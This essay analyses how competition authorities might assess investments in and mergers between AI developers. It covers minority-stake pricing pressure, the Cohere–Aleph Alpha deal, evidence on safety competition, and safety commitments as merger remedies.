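Large technology companies have mostly invested in AI developers without buying them. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) closed its reviews of these deals after deciding that it could not treat them as mergers, so it did not fully analyse their effects on competition or establish whether they were harmless. The lowest level of control that British law recognises is material influence, the ability to affect a company's commercial policy. Weil, a law firm, notes that the CMA found no such influence in Microsoft's deal with the French developer Mistral or Google's investment in Anthropic, and that Amazon's investment in Anthropic did not meet the revenue or share thresholds. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) found in March 2025 that Microsoft's influence had not grown into control.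 Macfarlanes' *Open and shut lessons from the CMA's Microsoft OpenAI merger inquiry* explains that one reason was that changes to the partnership had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for computing power.

### How a minority stake changes prices

An investor can gain from a rival's sales without controlling the rival. Suppose Firm A owns 20% of Firm B and has no say in its decisions. When Firm A raises its price and loses 100 lots of a million tokens, 30 go to Firm B, which earns $180 on them. Firm A's share of that is $36, or 36 cents for each lot it lost. If f is the fraction of Firm B's profit that belongs to Firm A,

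UPP on Firm A's model = f × D × (pB − cB)

If Firm A buys a 20% stake in Firm B and there are no cost savings, the upward pressure on Firm A's prices is a fifth of what a full merger would produce, so its GUPPI is 3.6% instead of 18%. Firm B's incentives don't change, because it owns no part of Firm A.

Control makes a surprising difference. If Firm A could also set Firm B's price, it would bear only 20% of any loss at Firm B but keep the whole gain at Firm A. For every 100 lots that Firm B lost, Firm A would earn $180, and it would accept a loss of up to $900 at Firm B to get it. The pressure on Firm B's price is then

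UPP on Firm B's model = D × (pA − cA) / f

| Firm A's stake in Firm B | UPP on Firm A's model | UPP on Firm B's model |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, no influence | $0.09 | $0 |
| 20%, no influence | $0.36 | $0 |
| 20%, full control | $0.36 | $9.00 |
| 50%, full control | $0.90 | $3.60 |
| 100% | $1.80 | $1.80 |

The $9 is an extreme case, because Firm B's other shareholders would object to losing money for Firm A's benefit, and company law usually gives them some protection. But the example shows why an authority should ask about board seats and vetoes as well as the size of the stake.

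Cloud companies that invest in AI developers often supply them with processors too. Suppose Firm B buys computing power from Firm A, and Firm A makes a $1 profit on the amount needed to serve a million tokens. Each million tokens of sales that moves to Firm B then earns Firm A $2.20, with $1.20 from its 20% stake and $1 from the supply contract. This raises UPP from 36 to 66 cents. The $1 doesn't count if Firm A's processors are full, because Firm A could have sold the same capacity to someone else.

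A passive stake has a smaller effect on safety than a merger. Firm A's $1 million defence against prompt injection took 60,000 lots from Firm B, so a 20% stake in Firm B would reduce the defence's value to Firm A by $72,000, from $1.2 million to $1.128 million. That is still more than the defence costs, so Firm A would fund it. The stake would put at risk only projects that were already barely worth funding.

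Houthoff's *Unpacking the EU's Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* reports that, under the April draft, a non-controlling stake above 5% could support a finding of harm. In the example, a 5% stake implies a GUPPI of only 0.9%, so 5% seems a sensible limit for passive investors. However, the EU's merger rules cover only changes of control, so the Commission could consider an existing minority stake when reviewing a new merger but could not normally use those rules against the stake alone. The Clayton Act is broader and can cover partial share purchases, except those made solely as an investment.

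### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

On 16 September 2026, the Canadian developer Cohere and the German company Aleph Alpha signed a merger agreement. The combined company will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys (2026), in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha to take on*). The deal is reportedly worth $20 billion (Deutscher (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). No authority appeared to have ruled on it by early December.

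Cohere and Aleph Alpha both sell to businesses and governments that want to keep control of their data. *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, says that Cohere develops the Command models, which customers can run on their own computers. Aleph Alpha has moved from developing frontier models to making software that fits AI into a customer's systems. Cohere's annual recurring revenue reached $240 million this year, while Aleph Alpha took in less than €1 million in 2023.

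Based on those figures, the Commission would not normally review the merger unless a large shareholder's sales also count. National competition authorities might review it, and Germany also screens foreign investment for security reasons.

The overall diversion ratio from Cohere to Aleph Alpha is probably very low. Aleph Alpha's revenue was tiny, and its main product now runs on top of a model instead of replacing one. For some customers, such as a ministry that uses Aleph Alpha's software with a Cohere model, the two products may be complements, in which case a merger would push prices down.

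Even if the average effect is small, the effect on one group of customers could be large. Suppose Cohere won 100 contracts and Aleph Alpha was the runner-up in five. The diversion ratio is then 0.05, and at a 60% margin GUPPI is only 3%. But if four of those five were among ten contracts with German public bodies, the ratio for that group is 0.4 and GUPPI is 24%. Because these customers negotiate, the merged company could charge them more without raising anyone else's price. These numbers are invented, but an authority could get the real ones from tender records in a few weeks. It would also want to know how often Mistral was a good third option.

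The safety diversion ratio could be higher than the price diversion ratio, because a ministry that insists on a non-US supplier has few to choose from. This matters less if Aleph Alpha had stopped winning such contracts before the deal.

The companies present the merger as a way to create a stronger rival. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (Potter, 2026) describes it as an attempt to rival OpenAI and Anthropic, and Cohere (2026) calls the result the first transatlantic "sovereign AI" solution, meaning AI that a country or company can control itself. Calling the merged company a rival at the frontier is an exaggeration, since Cohere's revenue of $240 million is about half a percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue for the second quarter of 2026. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, plans to invest €500 million and supply computing power, but Mistral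 raised six times that amount the week before.

The claim is more believable for customers who want to run models on their own computers. Cohere has the models, while Aleph Alpha has German staff and presumably knows what German public bodies require. An authority would still ask whether Schwarz could have invested in Cohere directly, and whether Cohere and Aleph Alpha could have worked together under a contract. If so, customers could have got most of the benefit without the merger. On the public evidence, the deal looks unlikely to do much harm outside a small group of German customers.

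### What to request about safety

For a merger of larger providers, the authority would need evidence that the two compete on safety and that losing this competition would change how much they spend on it. Most of this evidence is in the companies' own files.

| What to request | What would suggest harm |
|---|---|
| Records of won and lost contracts, with security questionnaires | Firm B often wins the customers that Firm A loses over security |
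| Papers in which managers approved or rejected safety projects | They cite Firm B's test results or the risk of losing customers to it |
| Safety budgets by project, and plans for combining the teams | The plans cut work that only one of the firms was doing |
| Timelines of incidents at each firm | Firm A fixed its own weakness faster after customers compared it with Firm B |
| Test results for each model, with and without safety filters | The firms took turns in the lead, each improving after the other did |

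A document's date matters as much as its content. An email from two years before the deal, in which a manager asks for money because Firm B's agent resists more attacks, is much better evidence than a presentation that lawyers reviewed during the negotiations. Investigators could also count how often Firm A responds to each rival's safety improvements. If Firm A funded a new defence within a month of six of Firm B's last eight improvements, but only one of Firm C's last eight, Firm B is probably the rival that keeps Firm A investing.

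When internal documents rarely mention a rival, the omission is harder to interpret for safety competition than it was in the Inflection case. Microsoft's product managers had good reason to watch important rivals, so the few mentions of Inflection were some evidence that it was not one. A security team mainly watches attackers. Its documents may never mention Firm B, even if the sales department asked for the security budget because customers were comparing the two firms. The authority would need to read the sales and safety documents together.

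Safety budgets can also mislead. A provider may label ordinary reliability work "safety", or move a safety engineer to a product team without changing the engineer's work. Budgets also leave out delayed releases, which may cost more than any item they include. An authority would do better to ask how many people worked on each task, how much computing power they used and when tests delayed a release. It could then compare the answers with the merged company's plans for the same tasks.

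An authority would need separate evidence on external safety, because win-loss records would contain almost no information about it. To assess whether the merger would encourage longer testing, the authority could look for past releases that managers brought forward because a competitor was about to launch. The merging firms' argument would have some support if that competitor was usually Firm B, but if it was usually another firm, the merger would remove little of the pressure to release early.

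### Entry, efficiencies and failing firms

Merging firms often argue that a new competitor would replace the one that disappeared. The CMA accepts this only if entry would be timely, likely and sufficient. An entrant might meet that test for price but not for safety, because cautious customers such as banks are slow to approve new suppliers. It could therefore hold down the price per token well before it affected the merged company's security budget.

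The April draft of the EU guidelines accepted longer periods for entry in some industries. In AI, a longer period could help merging firms answer concerns about prices, since a rival may need a year or two to train and sell a leading model. It would not help customers who have to rely on the merged company's defences in the meantime.

Firms can also defend a merger by pointing to efficiencies, meaning the cost savings or improvements it makes possible. The European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2026) list three tests: whether the authority can verify the benefit, whether the benefit depends on the merger, and whether consumers gain. A shared safety team could meet all three if the companies showed which defences they would extend to both models and why licensing those defences would not achieve the same result. A general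 promise that more data will improve safety would probably fail the first test.

The draft treated such arguments more generously than the old rules did. A&O Shearman's *EU merger control reimagined* (2026) notes that the draft applied the same "more likely than not" standard to benefits as to harms. The draft also discussed collective benefits and benefits outside the affected market. This could let merging AI providers argue that a longer testing period protects the public, an argument US law may not allow. They would still have to show that the merged company would test for longer.

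In a failing-firm defence, the merging companies argue that the merger does no harm because one of them was about to disappear anyway. Authorities generally ask whether the firm would have closed without the deal and whether a buyer that posed less of a threat to competition was available. Large losses like OpenAI's aren't enough to show that a firm would close, because investors may be paying for future growth.

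If Firm B would close without the merger, its customers would have one fewer provider either way, so the 13% price rise in the running example would no longer measure the merger's effect. The merger might help by keeping Firm B's model on sale. But selling Firm B to a cloud company with no leading model of its own would preserve more competition, even if that company offered less money. In the Inflection case, nobody argued that the company would have failed, and the CMA compared the merger with the conditions that existed before it.

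Safety complicates the choice of buyer. A developer that is running out of money may lose its security staff while it still holds the parameters of a powerful model, and those parameters could be stolen before the authority decides. The authority could let the buyer pay for security during the review without letting it set prices or see Firm B's customer contracts.

### Whether a safety commitment could be a remedy

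When a merger would do harm, an authority can block it or accept a remedy. Authorities usually prefer to have the companies sell part of the business, because the new owner then has its own reason to compete. Selling part of an AI company is harder than selling some of a retailer's shops. Firm B could transfer its model's parameters to another company, but the model would soon be out of date without the people who know how to improve it, as the CMA stressed about Inflection. Staff can refuse to move, so a sale would need to include good reasons for the researchers to stay, as well as computing power and customer contracts.

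The companies might offer a safety commitment instead. The simplest version, a minimum budget, is also the easiest to evade, because the merged company can relabel other spending as safety spending. A commitment to results is better, such as a promise that no more than 2% of attacks in an independent test will succeed. But attackers change their methods, and a target that looks strict in 2027 may be far weaker than what competition would have produced by 2029. Somebody the company doesn't pay or choose would need to update the test regularly.

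The merged company would also have a reason to do as little as possible. In an earlier example, cost savings kept the price at $10, but half the customers that safety attracted came from the merger partner. The $1 million defence was then worth only $860,000 to the company, so keeping a promise to fund it would lose the company $140,000. If an inspector caught only half of all broken promises, the fine would have to exceed $280,000 per project to make breaking them unprofitable. Setting a fine that large is easy, but agreeing on whether the company had done the work is difficult.

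A safety commitment does not limit prices, so it makes most sense when the evidence shows that a merger is unlikely to raise them much but poses a specific danger to safety, such as a plan to close the only team that tests coding agents for hospitals. The authority could require the company to keep that team for three years, report incidents to customers promptly, and let customers leave without penalty after a serious incident. The right to leave would restore some of the pressure from competitors if a good competitor remains.

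Commitments on external safety have a weaker basis in merger law, because a remedy is supposed to fix the harm to competition that the authority has found. If the merger doesn't cause the risk of catastrophic misuse, a competition authority would struggle to justify conditions to reduce that risk. It would also be the wrong body to judge whether a test for biological weapons was good enough. A safety regulator could require adequate tests from every provider, and the requirement would still apply if the merger fell through.
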